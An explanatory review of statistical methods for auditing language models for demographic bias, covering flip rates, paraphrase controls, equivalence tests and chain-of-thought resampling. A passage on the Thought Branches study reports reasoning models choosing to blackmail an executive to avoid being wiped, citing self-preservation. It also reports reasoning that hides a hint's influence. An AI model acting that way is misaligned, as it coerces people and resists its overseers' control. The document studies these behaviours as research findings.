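Using the same seed reduced noise more for some models than for others. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer changed between patients less than a fifth as often with the same seed as with different seeds. The seed made no difference for models that wrote out long reasoning, probably because the two pieces of reasoning soon diverged. It also didn't help with GPT-4.1 mini, and the services for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one other model did not accept a seed. Young and Matthews did not send the same prompt and seed twice, which would have shown whether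 each service repeats its answers. An auditor can check this with a few calls before relying on seeds.

### What the pain audit could detect

Young and Matthews calculate the smallest difference that a test would detect with 80% power as 2.80 × s/√n, where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. This is the sample-size formula above, solved for the difference instead of the number of runs. With 30 or 60 pairs per patient description, the smallest detectable difference in strong-opioid recommendations was between 4 and 14 percentage points across the four models.

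Those limits apply only to the six cases in the test, because running more seeds adds pairs but no new kinds of patient. When Young and Matthews treated each case as one observation, they could not exclude differences of about 20 points, so they added 50 cases that a clinician had written for an older dataset, Q-Pain. No difference remained significant after correction for all 1,386 comparisons in the audit. When they corrected within each configuration separately, and so for fewer comparisons at a time, six differences remained significant. All six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

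Neither a nonsignificant result nor a flip rate within the floor shows equality, so Young and Matthews also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude differences larger than a chosen margin. On the Q-Pain cases, all 238 differences in pain severity were equivalent to zero within half a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were weaker: 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered them were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. Some models offered an opioid to nearly everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear.

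This is much better evidence of fairness than a comparison with the floor, because it gives the size of the bias that could remain. Whether a possible gap of 5 or 10 points is acceptable is a medical and ethical question. The result applies only to the configuration tested. Two copies of the same Gemma model, run at different numerical precision on different software, differed by about 25 points in how often they recommended the high dose on these cases.

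The choice of names also added noise to the audit. When the prompt gave only a name, Gemma appeared to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Most of this difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker. The average difference was 0.01 points instead of 0.13 when the comparison used the other name, Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only one name per group, an effect of the name Greg Baker could have looked like an effect of race.

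The p-values also varied because the software estimated them from random samples. One corrected p-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 between two analyses of the same data. Young and Matthews then increased the number of samples from 10,000 to 200,000 and gave each comparison its own seed.

### Fifty-seven runs out of sixty

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, October 2026) found a much more consistent pattern in teams of agents. In each team, five copies of one model assessed an emergency patient separately, discussed the case for two rounds and passed their assessments to a final step that made the decision. The audit covered five models and four patterns of communication, such as each agent reading all the others' answers or only the previous agent's.

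Wang and colleagues used 120 cases based on real emergency department records and changed only the patient's stated race. They ran each of the 20 combinations of model and communication pattern three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 57 of the 60 runs, the agent team rated patients as more urgent on average when they were described as Black than when they were described as White. In the other three runs, the average difference was exactly zero. The gap for each combination, averaged over its three runs, was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 levels on a five-level scale.

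The audit doesn't report how often a team changes its decision when nothing in the case has changed, so its flip rate would be hard to interpret alone. Across all combinations, urgency differed between the two versions in 559 of about 7,200 pairs, or 7.8%, which is close to the floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for some of their models. But noise alone would have split those flips roughly evenly, and 438 of them gave the Black patient more urgent care while 121 gave it to the White patient.

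The evidence of bias is stronger for some combinations than for others. In the Qwen3 team where every agent read all the others, 23 flips went one way and 6 the other, and the mid-p McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.001. In a Mistral team where each agent read only its two neighbours, the split was 20 to 13 (p ≈ 0.23). All 70 flips by the Llama teams went the same way.

The 60 runs are strong evidence that race had an effect within the 120 cases they all used. If race had no effect on any of those cases, fresh random draws would push the gap up about as often as down, even with the same patients in every run. But the runs are not 60 independent samples of patients, which limits how far the result extends to other patients.

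The Hispanic and Asian versions also usually received more urgent ratings than the White version, in 19 and 18 of the 20 combinations respectively. All three comparisons use the same White patients, so the difference may come from "White" lowering the urgency as much as from "Black" raising it. Comparing each version with one that states no race would help separate these explanations. Measuring how much a harmless change of wording affects the decision would also help, and the next section uses this control.

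Both audits of pain treatment suggest a small shift towards more care for Black patients, at least when the prompt states race explicitly, so their results are less contradictory than they look. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations that Young and Matthews tested on Q-Pain rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients', typically by 0.03 points. Young and Matthews required individual differences to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on the consistency of the direction and reported no significance tests.

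Wang and colleagues also conclude that every model has some communication pattern that amplifies its initial bias, and the missing floor matters more for this conclusion. For the Qwen3 team described above, the gap grew from 0.044 levels in the agents' first answers to 0.047 in the final decision, a difference of one level in one decision out of 360. The Phi-4 team with the same arrangement counts as amplifying its bias although its gap did not change. Changes as small as Qwen3's are well within the variation between three runs of the same MedGemma team, whose final gap ranged from 0.042 to 0.075.

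The audit also shows how an ablation can miss an attribute's influence in a system with several steps. Wang and colleagues removed race from the case description at the final step, but the gap changed by no more than about 0.02 levels in any combination and did not consistently shrink. The agents had already read the patient's race, and their urgency ratings reflected it, much as the clerk's note still disclosed the bank customer's nationality. An auditor who tested only the final step could wrongly conclude that race played no part in the decision. Removing race from every agent's file eliminates the gap, but only because the two versions of the patient are then identical.

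## Gender swaps compared with paraphrases in medical questions

A language model that changes its diagnosis when an auditor changes the patient from male to female may be sensitive to gender or to any change in the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested both explanations on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They dropped the questions where gender matters medically and those that don't ask for a diagnosis, which left 919. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped every word that gave the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing the gender.

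The paraphrase is a control edit, a change that should not matter, so its effect can be compared with that of the gender swap. Without it, an auditor might have reported that gender affects one diagnosis in seven. The remaining gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance (p = 0.27). But the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points, so the swap might still change about 3 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase does. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall but showed a clearer difference, with 7.4% changed by the gender swap and 6.0% by the paraphrase (p = 0.038).

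### Every edit also changes the wording

Yang and colleagues take their explanation from causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. In that field, a treatment is compound when it changes something else along with the thing under study. An auditor can change a patient's gender only by changing words, such as "he" to "she" or "28M" to "28F". Each of these edits also changes the input tokens and how well they fit the surrounding text. Two edits that convey the same gender may therefore have different effects, in which case "the effect of gender" has no single value.

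Sensitivity to wording is separate from rerun variation. A deterministic model has an instability floor of zero, but it might still change its answer when someone replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". Extra reruns, coupled sampling and a repeatable server don't remove this sensitivity, because it comes from how the model processes text. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a flip in their clinical agent may reflect the change in wording rather than the patient's group.

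The result of a gender swap can depend on which words the test changes. In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) changed both the first name and the stated gender of patients. With Gemini 3 Flash, among the cases where the rating changed, the woman got the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as the man. The ratio was 1.00 when they changed only the stated gender, but the two Gemini tests ran through different services, which may explain part of the difference. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the gender still gave a ratio of 1.57.

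Results for race can also depend on the cue, since an auditor can state race outright or suggest it with a name or a dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared such cues for race and gender, using the direction most of them agreed on as the reference. The result from a single cue differed from that reference 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

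An auditor could limit the claim to one exact wording, or try many wordings and check that the result holds. Yang and colleagues instead estimate how much the output changes when a question is only reworded, and ask whether a gender swap changes it more.

### Matching the length of the control

Longer edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues had a small Llama model judge whether patients could look after themselves at home, and it changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, but in 14% when the paraphrase altered 60%. A control that is too short therefore makes the edit under study look more influential than it is. They build a matched control as follows:

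1. They count the tokens that the gender edit changes, as a share of the original text.
2. They ask another model, GPT-5.2, for a paraphrase that changes the same share and keeps the meaning.
3. They measure the result, tell GPT-5.2 how far off it is and ask again, up to 50 times, until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. If no attempt gets that close, they use the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target.

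In one example, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of the 58 tokens. The matched paraphrase also changes one token, so a "somewhat intense" ache becomes "fairly intense".

That example also shows the method's main weakness, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A fairly intense ache is arguably worse than a somewhat intense one, so a doctor might reasonably respond to the difference. When paraphrases change the medical content, they change more answers than wording alone would, and the effect of a gender swap has to be larger to stand out. A gender swap that changes no more answers than a paraphrase may therefore still have an effect.

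Their second control adds the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the text. This control is easier to make, but its length doesn't match the edit's. It may also be relevant to the answer, since a patient with family nearby might manage better at home. The right control depends on the system. A later section describes using typos as controls for safety filters.

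### Changes that don't alter the decision

A flip rate records only the changes that cross the line between one answer and another. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the most likely answer is still "yes" and the flip rate misses the change entirely. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities, mainly with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

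P and Q are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit, M is the average of the two, and the sums run over the answers. The JSD is 0 when the probabilities are unchanged and 1 when the two sets of probabilities have no answer in common. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021. For each case, the auditor subtracts the paraphrase's JSD from the gender edit's and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

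Yang and colleagues tested the measures in simulations with known effect sizes. On one of the triage questions described below, JSD detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. However, JSD needs the model's token probabilities. An auditor who receives only text has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, and neither approach suits long free-text answers.

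### Rechecking MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues then applied their controls to a published result. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had edited each of 100 patient summaries and online health questions in four ways. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "sort of", or added colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and a group of medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, or needed a test or other resource. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the gender and style edits influenced the models more than the students.

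They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. A low value can mean either that the edit disrupted the answers or that the answers hardly vary. In Yang and colleagues' rerun, the smaller Llama model said yes to the resource question in 99 of 100 cases. Even if no edit had changed any of those answers, their mutual information would have been only 0.056, compared with 0.69 for someone who says yes half the time. The original models also gave almost every case the same answer on two of the three questions. Their lower mutual information is therefore weak evidence that they were more sensitive than the students.

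Yang and colleagues used two Llama models and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. Of the 120 tests (four edits, three questions, five measures and two models), five were significant after correction, all for colourful language with the smaller model. That edit changed the model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question, but with only 100 cases, the tests could have missed a small effect.

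Even the colourful result may be partly due to the length of the edits. The two style edits often rewrote more than half of a text, and GPT-5.2 struggled to write paraphrases that long. When the target was above 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of it, and the rest all fell short. Half of the colourful paraphrases still reached at least 97% of their target, so length probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Compared with the fixed sentence, which changes far less text, both style edits appeared to have large effects, but the gender edits still did not.

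The team also compared the edits with reruns, drawing ten answers to each prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than rerunning did, but only two also changed them more than the paraphrase did. The other 12 include the gender swap with the larger Llama on two of the three questions. An auditor who compared the edits only with reruns would have reported both results as effects of gender. The paraphrase test is also stricter in other ways and uses different measures, so the exclusion of all 12 can't be attributed to the paraphrase control alone.

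### Professors and nurses

Because the method rejects so many effects, Yang and colleagues checked whether it could detect a real one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama's answers, far more than a paraphrase did. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, made no clear difference.

They found a subtler effect in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. As the outcome y, they took the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse". They then fitted

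y(gender swapped) − y(paraphrased) = β × d + error

where d is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made the person a man. The estimate of β was −0.52 for the smaller model and −0.49 for the larger one, so making the person a woman moved both models towards "nurse". If a biography had left the model evenly divided, a shift of −0.5 would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

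A shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer, because the logit differences typically spread over 15 to 20 units and few biographies had one near zero. With the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's extra flips were no longer significant, but β still was. The regression could detect such a small effect because the gender swap shifted the logit difference consistently in one direction, while shifts caused by rewording tend to cancel out.

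### Equal flip rates can hide a direction

A gender effect no larger than a paraphrase effect can still be harmful. If rewording a question makes some patients' ratings more urgent and others' less urgent, the model has a fault, but one that doesn't favour either sex. Changing the patient's gender could alter just as many ratings and put women at a disadvantage in most of them.

DeepSeek-V3.1 did almost exactly this in a triage audit by Young and Matthews, who compared 9,346 pairs of patient records. In a second test, they removed the name, age and gender from both records in each pair.

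| Test | Ratings that differed | Woman rated less urgent, relative to man |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender swapped | 12.0% | 2.15 to 1 |
| Name, age and gender removed | 11.9% | 1.00 to 1 |

Removing those details should leave the two records in each pair identical or nearly so, making the second row close to a plain rerun. In the first test, the woman got the less urgent rating in about 765 of the flips and the man in about 355. Comparing only the flip rates would miss this imbalance and suggest that gender made no difference.

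When Young and Matthews removed the name and gender in the audit but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They attribute this to age, which is puzzling because both records in a pair give the same age. Some gendered wording may have survived, or the two sets of runs may have differed in another way. The ratio of 2.15 is well above 1.25, so the evidence of a bias against women is still strong, but the exact size of the bias is uncertain.

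Yang and colleagues also reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios, 70 of which state the person's age, race and gender outright. Describing the person as Black instead of white moved the larger Llama towards "yes" by an average of 1.00 on the log-odds scale, twice the shift in the biographies. But none of the 14 comparisons of race, gender and age showed a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. Those tests measured how far the probabilities moved and ignored the direction. The average shift of 1.00 suggests that many of the 70 scenarios moved the same way, and the team does not report the average signed shift for the paraphrases. The tests show that the race edit was not unusually disruptive, but they leave open whether the model systematically favoured one group.

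### Finding out what a null result excludes

Auditors can make a result of "no difference" more informative by checking what their test could have found. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the applicants' names in job applications, credit files and emergency cases. Across 40,726 requests to five models, none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. They then tested the audit in several ways.

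As a placebo test, they ranked candidates whose names all suggested the same race and gender, and divided them into made-up groups. Any difference between those groups is a false positive. They also planted known biases in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller difference ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis could not reliably confirm a bias that small.

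Vohra and Ravikiran then used an equivalence test to limit how large any remaining bias could be. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models ranked one minority group 0.067 positions lower. Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a penalty larger than 0.052 positions for Black applicants in hiring. They could exclude only penalties above 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty as large as the earlier study's 0.067 remains possible in both.

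A control edit, such as a paraphrase, has to use the same cases as the edit it is meant to check. In the researchers' own paraphrase test, rewording the instructions appeared to shift the gap between Black and white applicants by 0.32 points, but the two groups in those runs had received different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the shift was only 0.01 points.

### Random words as a control

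*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports systematic bias in 11 models, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 3,000 short cases from ten fields, each in two versions that differed in the person's name or race, in the prestige of a source (a top JP Morgan analyst or a retail investor's blog), or in how the text framed a fact ("95% survived" or "5% died"). Each model judged 300 of the cases.

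| What changed | Average flip rate | Lowest and highest field |
|---|---|---|
| Name or race | 2.2% | 0% to 4.7% |
| Prestige of a source | 5.8% | 0% to 22.6% |
| Framing | 5.0% | 0.0% to 20.4% |

As a control, Basu and Chakraborty used 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of the decisions changed. Despite the paper's title, changing names altered fewer decisions than these edits did, with a rate below 5% in every field. The two papers largely agree on demographic edits. The bias that Basu and Chakraborty report concerns prestige and framing, and most of it comes from investment decisions.

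Their control is less careful than Yang and colleagues', because replacing an analyst with a blog changes more words than replacing one synonym. A second control in the paper does match the length. For each case, it replaces words in the same part of the text with random ones 20 times, and counts a win if the real edit's result (1 for a flip, 0 for none) exceeds the average for the random edits. A win rate above 55% is supposed to confirm the bias.

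This rule can't work for the effects in the table. A case where the real edit changes nothing scores 0, which can never exceed the average, so the win rate can't be higher than the flip rate. The highest flip rate in any field is 22.6%, well below 55%. The paper reports no win rates, so its evidence is the comparison with the 5% control. Random words also differ from a paraphrase as a control, because they can turn a sentence into nonsense, and a model might reasonably change its answer when the case no longer makes sense.

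Sensitivity to wording alone still doesn't easily explain the finance result. In the same field, changing a name flipped only 4.7% of decisions, so the models were more sensitive to some edits than to others. The prestige effect may not be a bias, since an investor might sensibly trust a professional analyst more than an anonymous blog. The framing result is easier to interpret when both versions state the same facts.

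Basu and Chakraborty also used a language model to compare the reasons given for the two verdicts, and judged that 80% of the 140 flips were "reasoned" because the reasons differed in meaning. This is weak support for that label, because a model that changed its verdict by chance would probably also write new reasons to match.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

These tests need short answers that are easy to count. For longer answers, an auditor can use the shuffling test from the first section. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) first proposed it in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, under the name distribution-based perturbation analysis. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and the auditor compares the lists. With 20 answers to each prompt, this gives 190 similarities among the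 answers to the original prompt and 400 between those answers and the answers to the edited prompt. The effect size is the JSD between these two sets of similarities.

If b of B shuffles give an effect size at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). The shuffles reuse existing answers, so they need no further runs of the model. With three answers per prompt, there are only 20 ways to divide the pool, so even the most extreme result can't give convincing evidence.

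The 2024 version shuffled the similarities instead of the answers. Each answer contributes to many similarities, so one odd answer lowers a whole group of them together, and shuffling them separately can make a chance difference look significant. In the 2025 version, Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers themselves, which is valid when the edit has no effect and the runs are independent.

### How the embedding changes the result

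Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a health question with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected "Act as a doctor" to change little and "Act as a child" to change a lot. They then repeated the analysis with four embedding models. The table shows effect sizes for three of them, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.03* |
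| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.35* |

With Ada, three of the eight roles tested had a significant effect. With each of the other embeddings, all eight did, including the four medical roles. The robot instruction also had a larger effect than the doctor instruction with Ada but a smaller one with Jasper. An auditor who tried several embeddings and reported only one could choose the conclusion, so auditors should choose the embedding before they see the results.

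An embedding can also miss the most important difference between two answers. Two long assessments that agree on everything except whether to admit the patient may have very similar embeddings. If the answer contains a decision, the auditor should extract it and compare the rates directly. In Rauba and colleagues' tests, no role had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens, so a null result on a long case file is only weak evidence that the change had no effect.

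The p-value from this method accounts for rerun variation but not for the compound treatment. It tests whether two prompts produce the same answers, and a harmless paraphrase may well give a significant difference too. The auditor therefore needs to run the same analysis on a control edit and compare the effect sizes. With the Jasper embedding, the doctor and child instructions both have significant effects (p < 0.001), but the child instruction's effect is about seven times as large.

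## Resampling the reasoning steps of a language model

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each sentence and then uses it as input for everything that follows. Suppose the bank's monitor writes "The customer is Lebanese", then "That makes the transfers riskier", then the answer FLAG. If the auditor deletes only the first sentence, the second still carries its effect. If the auditor also deletes everything after the first sentence and lets the model continue, the model may write the same idea again, because the nationality is still in the file.

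### The Thought Anchors method

A common test stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. This undervalues an early sentence that matters only because of the steps it leads to. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead. They score a sentence Sᵢ as follows:

1. They cut the reasoning just before Sᵢ and have the model write 100 continuations, each with a final answer. Every continuation begins with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ.
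2. They keep only the continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ. An embedding model measures the similarity, and the cut-off is the median, so about half of all replacements qualify.
3. They cut the reasoning just after Sᵢ and generate another 100 continuations, which all contain it.
4. They compare the two distributions of final answers.

In words, the importance of a sentence is the divergence between the answers the model gives after writing something different and the answers it gives after writing that sentence. In symbols,

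importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

where A′ is the final answer after a replacement, A is the final answer when Sᵢ stays, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

The sum runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the monitor flags 62% of the time with a sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is 0.03 with natural logarithms. If the rates are 90% and 50%, it is 0.51. The divergence is never negative, so a sentence that makes a flag less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

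### Plans and second thoughts

Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem they analysed one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence in a typical one would take more than 14,000 continuations.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt, or went back on an earlier step were the most important. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although calculations made up a third of all sentences. The older test, which forces an immediate answer, ranked calculations highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation may change what the model would answer at that moment even when an earlier plan had made the calculation almost inevitable. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

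In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer falls over the next few sentences. In sentence 13 it switches to a plan to convert the number to decimal, and that chance rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which needs 19 bits. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

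The problems were chosen because their answers varied between runs. If the bank's monitor flags a customer no matter what reasoning it writes, every sentence of that reasoning will score zero.

### How much of a score is noise

A share near 0.5 estimated from 100 continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05. If filtering leaves 50 continuations, the standard error rises to 0.07, and with ten it is 0.16. A comparison of 50 filtered continuations with 100 unfiltered ones has a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a turning point like sentence 13, but, as with the clinical agent, detecting a difference of ten points takes hundreds of runs per condition.

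Noise also inflates the KL divergence, which counts differences in either direction. When a sentence has no effect and two answers are equally likely, 100 continuations on each side give an average score of about 0.01. If only ten survive the filter, the average is about 0.06, twice the score of a real 12-point effect. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten continuations are unreliable. This bias probably doesn't explain their main result. Calculations produced fewer replacements with a different meaning than plans did, so noise should have inflated the scores of calculations more.

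In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured the noise by comparing separate sets of continuations from the same points. The noise fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations. With few continuations, the likely answer seemed to shift at nearly every step, but most of those shifts disappeared when they used hundreds, and only a few abrupt changes remained.

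They also reduced the noise by detecting the abrupt changes and averaging over neighbouring steps between them. For a reasoning model, this made 30 continuations per sentence about as accurate as 93 without it. With 100 continuations, the gain was only about 10%, and at the largest changes smoothing was slightly worse than the raw data.

A limit on the length of continuations can create an apparent turning point, and sampling more continuations won't correct this. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, studied two small models on 89 mathematics problems, allowing each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Some apparent turning points occurred only because the remaining work had become short enough to fit within the limit. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from only the first 16 tokens of its reasoning.

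Bulut then compared continuing the existing text with starting again at the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem showed a large advantage from the existing text that a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens could not match. Thought Anchors compares cuts one sentence apart, so a length limit should distort its scores much less than it distorts a curve over the whole chain.

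### When a deleted idea comes back

Thought Anchors filters continuations by checking only whether the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. If the monitor writes "Let me look at the transfers" instead of "The customer is Lebanese", the continuation passes, even if the next sentence mentions the Lebanese passport. The customer's nationality then seems unimportant because the model has mentioned it again.

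In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure an idea's resilience, which is the number of times they must remove it before it stays absent. They cut the reasoning just before the sentence that expresses the idea, generate a new continuation, and find the sentence in it closest in meaning to the original. If that sentence is similar enough, they cut just before it and generate again. They repeat this until the idea no longer returns or they reach a set limit.

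Their revised score, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

This solves one problem but can bias the comparison, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. Suppose the monitor usually mentions nationality when it is already likely to return a flag. Continuations that never mention nationality will then end in a clear more often, even if mentioning it has no effect. The risk is greatest for sentences that state a plan, since a continuation that never mentions the plan will seldom carry it out.

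### Does a stated motive drive the decision?

Macar and colleagues applied the score to a fictional scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. They took 20 chains of thought from each of four reasoning models, all of which ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than for any other type. Their revised importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about four percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail scored higher, although the selection problem may explain part of the difference. The original score had differed little between types.

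Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences mostly justify a decision after the fact, but they don't consider the result conclusive. The emails about the wipe stay in the prompt, so removing the sentences doesn't remove the threat behind them. The result shows that writing these sentences has little effect on the decision, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the threat itself.

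### Why handwritten edits can mislead

Earlier researchers often tested reasoning by inserting sentences they had written. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model produced at the same point. For instance, they searched the model's continuations for sentences expressing doubt and inserted one. They also used sentences from other models and from the same model's other chains of thought.

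Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while the models' own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated it. In one example, a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" had no effect on the model's plan, but after its own sentence "However, that's speculative", the model dropped the plan it was considering and turned to another.

The table shows what happened in the text immediately after an insertion. The remaining cases fall into a third category, in which the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan.

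| Task | No effect: handwritten | No effect: model's own | New plan: handwritten | New plan: model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 11.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 7.1% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2% | 32.3% | 64.7% | 55.1% |

A handwritten sentence may not fit what came before, so the model may ignore or correct it, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that doubt has no influence on the decision. In mathematics, however, handwritten sentences have a stronger effect than the model's own, perhaps because a correction there depends less on its context. The two kinds of sentence can also differ in content. "That's speculative" is a specific objection to the plan, while "I'm not sure" could apply to anything. As with gender swaps, the effect of adding doubt depends on the wording.

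### Influences the reasoning never mentions

A feature of the prompt can also affect the reasoning without being mentioned in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to give the suggested wrong answer, and for each picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump.

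An auditor who deletes a hint but keeps the reasoning written under it can therefore miss much of the hint's influence. However, keeping more of any reasoning that ends in B would probably make B more likely, so it would be useful to compare these results with reasoning that reached B without a hint. More direct evidence of the hint's influence is that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less.

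In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decided whether to interview job candidates whose names suggested a race and gender. Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of eight résumés and four names, but only one new continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the interview rate after the sentences in each group, which estimates the effect of a recurring type of sentence much better than the effect of any single sentence. Sentences more common for the Black woman than for the White man tended to raise the chance of an interview, though the correlation was modest (r = 0.25).

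A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to differences in which sentences appeared. That figure doesn't come from resampling, and sentences that only state a decision already made could inflate it.

### AttriCoT and the fixed text

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, which keeps the original chain of thought and generates no new text. It applies the scoring used for a fixed answer to every sentence of the reasoning. The software removes one sentence from the prompt or the reasoning, then computes the average log-probability per token of each later sentence in a single pass through the model. A linear model turns the changes in these averages into scores. With single removals and no penalty on the weights, each score is the fall in average log-probability.

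A five-sentence problem with 144 sentences of reasoning takes about 150 passes, while resampling takes more than 14,000 continuations. As with a fixed answer, the scores have no sampling noise but apply only to this one text.

On a set of school mathematics problems, Wei and colleagues removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of later text fell. Depending on the model, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of a fixed-text method from *Thought Anchors*. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling, and their measure favours AttriCoT because both are based on likelihood.

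As with other features, removing one reasoning step at a time can understate a step's importance when other steps make up for its loss. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could often still reach the right answer after a change to a single important step, because other steps contained enough information. AttriCoT can also remove pairs of sentences, but this improved its results only slightly.

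The two methods can score the first sentence of the monitor's three-line reasoning differently. Suppose that removing "The customer is Lebanese" while keeping "That makes the transfers riskier" lowers the probability of FLAG from 0.90 to 0.88. AttriCoT then gives the first sentence a low score for its effect on the verdict, though it may give it a high score for its effect on the second sentence. Suppose also that the monitor flags only half the time when it writes something else at the start and continues freely. Thought Anchors then gives the first sentence a high score, because it also counts the effect that passes through the second sentence.

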